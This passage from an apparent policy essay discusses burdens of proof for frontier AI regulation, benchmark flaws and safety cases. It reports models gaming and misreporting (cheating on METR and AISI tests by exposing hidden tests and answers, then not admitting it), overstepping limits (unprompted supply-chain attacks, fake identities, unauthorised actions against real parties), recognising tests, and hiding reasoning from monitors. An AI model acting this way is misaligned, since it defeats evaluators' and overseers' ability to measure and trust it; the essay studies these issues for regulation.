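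Miotti partly concedes the point. *Taking control* suggests, for example, that a company might have to show that its model cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that getting around its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. But it also says that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety.

But this is an objection to the standard of proof, and it would apply equally if the government bore the burden. Officials who had to prove beyond all doubt that a model was dangerous could never stop one. A law can put the burden on developers and require them to show only that the risk is below a threshold, as affirmative safety does. Miotti cites a goal that the American nuclear regulator set in 1986, which limits the increase in cancer risk for people living near a reactor to 0.1 per cent.

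*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes regulating large training runs gradually. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs. Later they would have to assess the risks, and eventually they might need approval, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. A run would not go ahead unless regulators were assured that the risks were low enough. The company would bear the burden of proof, but it could meet this standard without showing that the run carried no risk, just as rocket launches are approved even though a rocket might explode.

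Another commenter agreed with Akash but preferred the phrase "burden of evidence". The commenter expected that, in practice, a company would report how much effort it had put into red-teaming and say that it had found no problems. "Evidence" is the better word, since "proof" suggests certainty, but Akash was complaining about this kind of report too. The value of such a report depends on how likely the testing was to find a danger if there was one. The regulator would have to set a minimum for that likelihood, or Larkfield could meet its burden with a weekend of testing.

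The standard of proof can also rise with the danger. Anthropic suggests that when a model first becomes plausibly capable of serious sabotage, the argument for safety might be fairly simple and rely mostly on what the model cannot do. For AI systems that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends "very high evidentiary standards", because those systems may have produced much of the evidence and could have manipulated it.

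Another worry in the discussion was that officials would settle on one kind of evidence, such as outsiders' tests of how a model behaves. Testers have to outwit a deceptive model to catch it, whereas a good training method might prevent the deception. If officials treated any model that passed the tests as safe, companies would have little reason to get better at training models not to deceive. Officials could also accept evidence about training, but then it would be harder to tell Larkfield in advance what to submit.

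A high enough standard can amount to a ban. Readers of Anthropic's earlier policy generally took it to require protection against state-backed thieves for models above certain thresholds, which the company's leaders thought its models might reach within two years. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that there was no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar.

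*Taking control* also proposes an explicit initial ban on companies training any model with more than 10^24 operations, whatever evidence they offer. Only a single multinational body could do such work. Larkfield's planned model would use 300 times that many operations. Miotti's burden of proof would apply only to less powerful models, between a lower threshold and the 10^24 limit.

### Careful developers and careless ones

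Another reply to Akash was that strict rules might stop a responsible developer from deploying very powerful AI first, and let a less responsible one do so instead. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2026 for dropping its commitment to keep its models' risks acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

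Anthropic now promises to require a strong argument for safety from itself, and to delay as needed, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lasts only as long as the company believes it has a significant lead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that honesty about such limits is better than commitments a company would not keep. But it warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

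This is a good argument against one company taking on the burden of proof alone. It is weaker against a law, which can bind careless companies too, but it still has some force if the law cannot reach foreign developers or exempts small ones. Even then, the competitive harm depends on how strict the rule is and whom it covers, and it could occur whoever bears the burden. If the US government could stop a model on slight evidence, American developers might fall behind foreign ones even though the government bore the burden. A developer that had to meet a modest standard might lose very little. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that companies already assess risks when they plan a frontier training run, so sharing a good assessment with the government would add little work.

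### A worked example

An example shows how the burden and the standard of proof are related. Suppose a regulator has 100 applicants and believes that two are unsafe, but does not know which. The odds that any one of them is unsafe are 2 to 98, or 0.0204. The regulator can err by admitting an unsafe applicant (a false pass) or by refusing a safe one (a false block). Suppose also that a false pass is 100 times as bad as a false block.

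If a false block costs one unit, admitting everyone costs 200 units, because there are two false passes at 100 each. Refusing everyone costs 98. With no further evidence, the regulator should refuse. In general, it should admit an applicant only if:

odds of being unsafe < cost of a false block ÷ cost of a false pass

The limit here is 1/100, or 0.01, and 0.0204 is too high.

Now the regulator gets a test that catches 80 per cent of unsafe applicants and wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe ones. A pass is evidence of safety, because 90 per cent of safe applicants pass but only 20 per cent of unsafe ones do. The odds change as follows:

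odds after a pass = odds before × (share of unsafe applicants that pass ÷ share of safe applicants that pass)

That gives 0.0204 × 0.2/0.9, or 0.0045, so the regulator should admit an applicant that passes. If the test caught only 40 per cent of unsafe applicants, the odds after a pass would be 0.0204 × 0.6/0.9, or 0.0136, and the regulator should refuse even applicants that pass. With the same rate of false blocks, a test would have to catch at least 56 per cent of unsafe applicants for a pass to justify admission.

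If an exclusion list names one of the two unsafe applicants and none of the safe ones, the odds that an unlisted applicant is unsafe are 1 to 98, or 0.0102, which is just too high. If the regulator then applies the weaker test, the odds for an applicant that passes fall to 0.0068, which is low enough. Neither tool is good enough alone, but the two together are, provided the test works equally well on unlisted companies.

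If a false pass is only 10 times as bad as a false block, the limit rises to 0.1. The starting odds are well below it, so the regulator can admit everyone without a test. The table gives the total loss under each policy for the 100 applicants, excluding the cost of running the tests.

| Policy | False pass costs 100 | False pass costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 98 | 98 |
| Admit everyone | 200 | 20 |
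| List only | 100 | 10 |
| Weaker test only | 129.8 | 21.8 |
| Better test only | 49.8 | 13.8 |
| List and weaker test | 69.8 | 15.8 |
| List and better test | 29.8 | 11.8 |

If a false pass counts as a loss of 100, an applicant with no evidence is refused, so the applicant bears the burden of proof. It needs evidence that roughly halves the odds that it is unsafe. If a false pass counts as a loss of 10, an applicant with no evidence is admitted, so the government bears the burden and needs evidence that raises those odds about fivefold. Failing the better test raises them eightfold, which is enough to justify a refusal, but failing the weaker test raises them only fourfold.

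The right burden of proof and the choice of rule therefore both depend on the stakes, the starting odds and the quality of the evidence. For example, the list alone gives the lowest overall loss when a false pass counts as a loss of 10, but the list with the better test does when it counts as 100.

Akash's first reason is about the stakes. If a false pass were a million times as harmful as a false block, a test that wrongly failed 10 per cent of safe applicants could be allowed to miss only about one unsafe applicant in 22,700. No developer could qualify without an extraordinarily good test. The commenter who feared a ban would then be right, because of the high stakes and the weak tests.

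### What the example leaves out

Nobody knows the true starting odds that an applicant is unsafe. If only one applicant in 200 were unsafe, the regulator could admit everyone, even with the harm of a false pass set at 100. If ten in 100 were unsafe, the odds that an applicant who passed the better test was unsafe would be 0.025, and the regulator should refuse everyone. Two officials who agreed about the harms and the tests could therefore disagree about every applicant if they assumed different starting odds.

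In a related forum debate, an opponent of a pause in AI development argued that demanding proof of safety because AI is dangerous assumes the conclusion. The opponent added that much innovation might never have happened if inventors had always faced this demand. Another participant proposed dividing the burden. Critics would first have to show that AI in general could be dangerous, which this participant thought they had already done, and manufacturers would then have to show that their particular systems were safe. This fits the example fairly well, since general evidence sets the starting odds and tests of a particular model change them. But knowing that AI could be dangerous isn't enough for the regulator to choose between starting odds of one applicant in 200 and ten in 100.

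The example also measures every harm on a single scale. A real regulator would have to compare deaths in an epidemic with delayed medical research and a start-up's lost sales, and the people harmed by a false pass are often not the ones harmed by a false block. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved how developers could apply criteria for acceptable risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. A regulator could at least publish how many times worse it considers a false pass than a false block, so that people could argue about it.

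The regulator in the example decides once, but a real one can refuse an applicant now and reconsider in six months. Waiting is worth little unless someone uses the time to gather evidence. Suppose Larkfield passes the weaker test and then a second, equally weak one. If the two tests are independent, the odds fall to 0.0091 and the regulator can admit Larkfield. But two similar tests might miss the same dangerous models, and the second pass would then add little. Waiting is worth most when a mistake is hard to reverse, so a developer that plans to publish its weights should face more delay than one that does not.

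Finally, the example treats the pool of applicants as fixed, although companies will respond to the rule. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies rules designed to deter non-compliant companies from applying without deterring compliant ones. In its scheme, a company pays an entry fee and receives a licence that caps its earnings based on the evidence about its product.

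Suppose the fee is $10 million, and the licence lets a company earn $12 million if it passes the weaker test and nothing if it fails. A safe company has a 90 per cent chance of passing, so it can expect to earn $10.8 million and will apply. An unsafe company has a 60 per cent chance and can expect only $7.2 million, so it will not apply. The test that was too weak for the fixed pool therefore works here, but the fee deters only companies that know they are unsafe. Larkfield might also be unable to pay it.

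Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can separate the two groups perfectly only under a certain condition, which is mainly that any random mixture of failing products must also count as failing. Checklists often break this condition. Suppose a company must score at least 50 per cent on each of two tests. It has one model that scores 90 and 30, and another that scores 30 and 90. Both fail, but if the company sends each question to one of them at random, it scores about 60 on both tests and passes. A regulator that sees only the answers could reject that pattern of results, but it would then also reject an honest company whose single model scored 60 on both.

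## How much benchmark results can show

The regulator in the worked example knew what share of unsafe applicants its test would catch. A real regulator could not know this about an AI benchmark, because nobody has a large set of models known to be safe or dangerous to try it on. The regulator has to judge the benchmark indirectly, by looking at how it was built, how models reach their scores and whether those scores predict anything outside the test.

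### A score as a trigger and as a pass mark

Suppose a regulator gives Larkfield's model 100 hacking tasks and it completes 30. The regulator could use the score as a trigger and have experts review any model that completes more than 20. Or it could use the score as a pass mark and let any model that completes fewer than 40 go on sale. If faulty tasks wrongly trigger a review, Larkfield loses a few weeks before the experts clear its model. With a pass mark, a dangerous model could go on sale without further review because faulty tasks lowered its score.

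When a benchmark score triggers a review, every model that scores below the threshold in effect passes. Under Executive Order 14409, for example, a model with a low cyber score avoids the early government review. A regulator could reduce this problem by also reviewing a random sample of low scorers, perhaps one in ten.

In August 2026, OpenAI used test results as a trigger for further investigation of its unreleased Astra model. The company's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" level for the most serious ones. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on a few days of tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level for cyberattack. In the further investigation, Astra built an attack that escaped a web browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on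 the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control. OpenAI concluded from this evidence that Astra had reached the Critical level.

A regulator can learn more from a demonstration like this than from a test that finds no danger. A model that has broken out of a browser has the skill to do so, at least under the test conditions. If a model fails, it may lack the skill, but the testers may also have given it too little time or a faulty task, or it may have held back.

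A model may also fail a test by chance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ten times on a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the model completed the whole attack twice. If its true success rate is one in five, a tester who ran it once would have an 80 per cent chance of seeing no success. With three runs the chance is 51 per cent, and with ten it is still 11 per cent. A test with few runs can therefore miss an ability that a criminal could use by trying repeatedly.

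Testers also limit how much computing power a model may use on each task. AISI found that raising these limits changes both the measured capability and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving. A low score therefore applies only to a model working within the tested limit, and an attacker might have more computing power.

For this reason, a regulator should treat high and low scores differently. If a model carried out a dangerous attack and testers have checked how it did so, that result alone can justify refusing the model or attaching conditions. A low score alone should not be enough to admit a model that could do great harm. Larkfield would also have to show, for example, that its safeguards work and that the tests gave its model a fair chance to succeed.

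### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Even a widely used benchmark can contain many errors. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before a human fixed it, and hidden tests check the model's fix. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version to remove bad ones. Developers routinely quoted their scores when they released new models.

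OpenAI later audited the set and stopped reporting scores on it (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that the problem did not mention. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a working repair that gave the function another name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

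These were the problems that were hard for o3, so the same rate probably does not apply to the other 362. But 59.4 per cent of 138 is 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the whole set. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84 per cent. A government buyer that required 90 per cent could therefore have rejected an excellent model and accepted one that had memorised the answers.

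Models could have memorised the solutions, because the problems and their solutions were public and developers train models on public code. For some problems, every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one problem, its written reasoning showed that it remembered release notes about a parameter that the hidden tests required.

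OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. Its automated review flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates the share at about 30 per cent. The top score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Even if only 200 tasks were broken, a model that solved only the sound ones could score no more than about 73 per cent, so the leading models must have passed some broken tasks.

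Some of the broken tasks had tests that an incomplete repair could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models passed by copying solutions from the projects' own histories.

A test that rejects correct work makes a model look weaker than it is, while a leaked answer makes it look stronger. If a regulator is testing for dangerous skills, the first error can lead it to pass a model that has them, and the second can lead it to block a model that doesn't. The regulator could not correct for these errors by adjusting every score by the same amount, because their size varies from one model to another.

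The audits are partly encouraging because they show that people can find such faults, and OpenAI says AI systems now make the search cheaper. Both benchmarks drew their tasks from code that people had written for other purposes, and tasks written specially for testing may have fewer faults. Still, SWE-bench Verified was a cleaned-up version of an earlier test, and OpenAI took about a year and a half to abandon it.

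### Breaking the rules to get the answer

A sound question does not help if the model breaks the rules to answer it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon.

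METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass, and on another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR could count these attempts as failures, count them as successes, or discard them, and the choice greatly changed the result.

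| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a law required a special licence for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Sol would not need a licence if its horizon were calculated by the usual method, but it would under either of the other two. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol could not fully automate AI research. Experts could therefore reach a judgement after the benchmark had failed, but an official with only a pass mark to apply could not.

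There is no single correct way to count cheating on a benchmark. A company choosing a coding assistant should count it as failure, since the company wants working code. A regulator worried about cyberattacks should treat it as a warning, because finding a hidden answer in a computer system takes some of the same skills as hacking.

Other models have tried to cheat, as Sol did. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the institute checked its own hacking tests for actions that broke the rules or fell outside the task. All five models tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. AISI's use of "cheating" does not necessarily imply that a model meant to deceive anyone. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed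 some cases.

When asked about their conduct, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. In one test that a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems.

AISI staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and they believe that no undetected cheating has inflated the published figures. AISI warns that quick release decisions may not leave enough time for this work. A 30-day review could end before anyone had confirmed that the scores were genuine.

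### The software around the model

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it each task, keeps a record of its work and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning and condensing long sessions. Testing with the second harness also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

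Using only the standard harness would still not give a single score, because Astra's results on it ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on how much reasoning the testers told it to do.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when testers let it keep its earlier reasoning and summarised long sessions instead of cutting off the oldest part (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because its products do. ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness. It uses the standard one to compare developers on equal terms and the other to see what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it.

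Comparing scores from different harnesses can easily mislead readers. Several news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement on Sol's 7.8 per cent.

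A regulator testing for dangerous skills would also have to choose a harness. It should use the most effective one that a determined user could build, since a criminal has no reason to keep to the standard one. To rank applicants fairly, it would need to use the same harness for all of them. If a statute set a maximum score of 80 per cent without specifying the harness, whoever chose the harness could decide whether Astra passed.

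### Clear differences between models

A carefully built test can still separate models clearly. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. It has stronger defences than AISI's earlier networks, and its builders did not plant a route for an attacker to find. Each model started without login details and had to obtain the scrambled password of the administrator who controls the research systems.

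Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut one more short. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Sol never succeeded. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a gap.

Irregular, a commercial testing company, ranked the models in the same order using its own tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 27 per cent for Sol on the company's long attack scenarios. The two models were about equal at evading detection, so Astra's lead probably reflected more than a general ability to do well on tests.

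Small gaps between scores are much less informative. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 68.6 per cent. A limit of 70 per cent would block GPT-5.5 and allow Mythos Preview, although a few lucky or unlucky runs might reverse their order.

AISI's tests can also help a regulator estimate how long a restriction will matter. Two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had mostly measured a gap of six to ten months. If the gap stays the same, a rule that keeps a closed model off the market for a year will still be in force when open-weight models match its hacking skills.

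It is harder to say what success on Zero Energy means for a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated defences but no security team to respond to an attack. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside.

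Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The result is easily strong enough to trigger a closer review. It could also justify refusing to release the model without safeguards, but it is little evidence of what the model can do with them, because AISI tested it without safeguards.

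### Tests of behaviour, and models that recognise them

Zero Energy measured what a model can do when testers tell it to attack. A regulator also needs to know whether a model will attack without being asked. AISI tested this on a simulated internet before Astra's release, again with the model's cyber safeguards off. It watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack without being asked in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

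If Larkfield's new model attacked outsiders nearly five times as often as its old one, a regulator would be right to hold it back and ask why. But the exact attack rate depends partly on the instructions. Astra often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still completed some attacks.

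OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order to AISI's. The company built it after the attack on Hugging Face, to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. If a regulator saw only one of these tests, its view of which model was safer would depend on which test it saw.

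The two tests may measure different tendencies. OpenAI may also have trained Astra out of the behaviour its agents showed in July without affecting other kinds of overreach. AISI says that evaluators can learn a lot from past incidents but also have to find failures that no earlier model has shown. A score of zero on a test modelled on one incident doesn't rule out such failures.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. AISI calls this the main limitation of its supply-chain results, since Astra may have noticed signs that its internet was simulated. In an earlier experiment, AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and took steps to hide where it was. OpenClaw still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

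Developers look for signs that a model has recognised a test, but can easily miss them. In its safety documentation for Astra, OpenAI measures "metagaming", which includes reasoning about how testers will grade or monitor the model. The measure covers only the model's written reasoning, so it would not detect a model that recognised a test but wrote nothing about it.

METR also saw Sol reasoning about its test environment. It found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed it and would probably notice worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR might worry more, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. A pass mark for good behaviour is therefore especially hard to justify, because a model can pretend to behave well but can't complete a difficult attack unless it has the skill or finds a way to cheat.

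### Novices in a biology laboratory

A benchmark can measure a model accurately and still not predict harm, because harm often depends on what people manage to do with the model. For example, frontier models outperform experts on benchmarks about planning and troubleshooting biological experiments, so many people fear that they could help someone with no training make a biological weapon. But a novice may not know what to ask, or may be unable to carry out the answer with real equipment.

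Hong and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest public trial of its kind. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 language models. They registered the trial and analysis plans in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. Of the novices with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it.

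Anyone relying on the benchmarks alone would probably have expected the group with AI help to do better. The trial is therefore good evidence that a model with a high score does not automatically give novices a dangerous ability. A regulator that blocked those models because of their biology scores might have made a mistake.

The trial is much weaker evidence that AI gives no help at all. The percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. By a rough calculation, these numbers are compatible with AI help nearly doubling the completion rate or cutting it almost to zero. The trial also provides little evidence about experts, who could make better use of the same answers, or about the more capable models released since.

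A regulator could require a trial like this before admitting a model, but it would have to recruit participants and train supervisors, and the developer might have replaced the model by the time the results were ready. The trial would also need far more than 153 people to detect a small increase in such a rare success, and even a small increase might matter a great deal if success meant making a weapon.

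A benchmark is quick enough to run on every new model, and a high score can trigger safeguards while researchers use laboratory trials to find out how much the model really helps people. Anthropic did something similar with its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025.

### Training to the test

The usual objection to a published admission test is that developers will train their models to pass it. This may not matter much for a useful skill, because a model that practises thousands of programming problems may become better at programming. But a developer that wants a low score on a dangerous skill could train its model to fail the published hacking tasks, and the model might keep the skill and use it on other tasks. The developer could also train the model to behave acceptably only in the published scenarios.

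A regulator can make this harder by keeping most of the tasks secret. Larkfield would see a few samples to learn what kind of work to expect, and its model would get the rest for the first time during the examination. People have to write such tasks from scratch, because anything taken from public sources may already be in a model's training data. OpenAI, which recommends privately written tests, calls the approach "resource-intensive".

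Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If the regulator had used SWE-bench Verified as a secret test, Larkfield might have failed for not guessing the name of a function, with no way to find out why. Outside reviewers could check the tasks under a duty of confidentiality, and the regulator could show a rejected company the tasks that decided its case, though it would then have to replace them. Secret criteria also give officials room to treat applicants unfairly.

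A test does not stay secret forever. If a model runs on its developer's computers, each examination sends the questions there. The regulator could forbid the developer to keep them, but it would have to trust the developer to comply. The regulator could instead insist on running the model on its own machines, but that would require very good security.

Rotating the tests limits the damage from a leak, because last year's questions no longer count. The main expense is building new ones. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the Zero Energy network and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first attempt. The median run cost $168, so 12 runs would cost about $2,000, far less than the salaries of the people who built the network. A regulator that wanted a new network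 of this kind every month would need about five such teams working at once.

Rotation also makes scores harder to compare. If the spring test is easier than the autumn one, Larkfield may pass in April and an equally safe competitor may fail in October. The regulator can partly correct for this by running some older models on every new test, as AISI did with Sol on Zero Energy. Their scores show whether the test has become harder, but are less useful when they are all zero.

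Even when questions are secret and changing, a developer can choose a favourable harness or report only its best run unless someone else runs the test. Independent testers can also catch honest mistakes, such as the setup error that led OpenAI to correct Astra's published results on a medical benchmark in late September, nearly three weeks after it began releasing the model. But independent testers make mistakes too, as AISI's experience shows, and they may know less than the developer about how to get the best from a model.

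A tester's independence depends on the terms of its access. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions because of this review, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A law could give testers the right to access the model and publish their findings, except for trade secrets and dangerous details.

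Anyone who runs these tests also takes on their risks. AISI ran the same hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A regulator that examined models itself would need laboratories as secure as those it demanded from applicants. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which prevents this kind of accident but may also make it easier for a model to recognise the test.

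## What to do where no benchmark exists

Some risks have no benchmark, including a few for which nobody could build one safely. A regulator then has to use other evidence, and which evidence will help depends partly on why the benchmark is missing.

### Where measures are missing

Testers cannot safely run a full test of whether a model could help someone create a new pathogen, because a successful test would produce one. They test parts of the task instead, such as planning an experiment, but there is no accepted way to turn the results into a probability of an attack.

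Other abilities are too new to have a benchmark. Many people worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, but researchers have not agreed how to measure it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, describes OpenAI's suggestion that developers track perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They would use it with other tests to judge when a model had reached an agreed limit, which OpenAI did not specify.

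Methods exist for studying how models behave outside tests, but there is no accepted measure. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They also studied whether the models could tell a test from real use, an ability that can entirely invalidate an evaluation. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found no serious misbehaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. But the model remarked so frequently on possibly being in a test that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

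There is also no accepted measure of what many agents do together. Kasirzadeh (2024) warned in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that companies' safety policies neglected catastrophes that several models might cause jointly. Two years later, the outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the field lacked good ways to oversee groups of agents.

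No test can rule out hidden control by a hostile party, but investigators can narrow the possibilities by checking who owns the developer, where the weights came from and who can change them.

A developer's security against theft is the easiest quality to measure, because computer-security experts already have standards and can try to break in. RAND has proposed a scale of security levels for AI developers. Nobody has an accepted measure of whether a developer reports honestly or would stop a profitable project that had become dangerous.

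### A safety case for one claim

The most ambitious substitute for a benchmark is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It includes a claim, evidence, and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did.

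Suppose Larkfield wants its staff to use its new model as a coding agent, and the regulator fears the model might secretly work against the company. Apollo is examining a similar question at OpenAI by assessing four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Larkfield could use these claims as parts of one safety case.

**Claim:** In six months of internal use, the model will not get around the company's controls without someone noticing in time to stop it.

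**Argument:** The model is unlikely to try, and if it does try, the company's monitors will catch it.

**Evidence:**

- Training records show that Larkfield did not reward the model for getting around controls.
- Skilled testers tried to provoke such behaviour and failed.
- Logs of earlier internal use contain no attempts.
- Tests of the monitors show that they can detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

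The logs' value as evidence depends on how reliably the monitors catch attempts. Suppose Larkfield's staff plant 200 fake attempts in the logs and the monitors catch 190, or 95 per cent, but then find nothing in 10,000 real sessions. If the model had made one attempt in every 1,000 sessions, the monitors should have caught nine or ten, and the chance of their catching none would be less than one in 10,000. This appears to be excellent evidence that the model makes attempts less often than that.

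But a real attempt may be much subtler than a planted one. If the model has made about ten real attempts and the monitors catch only 5 per cent of such attempts, the chance of finding nothing is about 61 per cent. Larkfield's case therefore depends on the assumption that planted attempts resemble real ones, which Larkfield can support but not prove. Writing out the argument lets a reviewer find this assumption and challenge it.

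Evidence from monitoring may also get weaker as models improve. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder for monitors to understand than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. If Larkfield's model did the same, the company would have to retest its monitors and could not reuse last year's safety case.

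A safety case also covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Larkfield could defend every line above and still overlook the possibility that two copies of the model would cooperate to deceive a monitor.

### OpenAI's call for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration. The company admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

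The documentation would cover how the company trains a model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors it. Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the review that follows. A colleague who did not write the document looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the training run. The company must have a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem undermines the case. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time.

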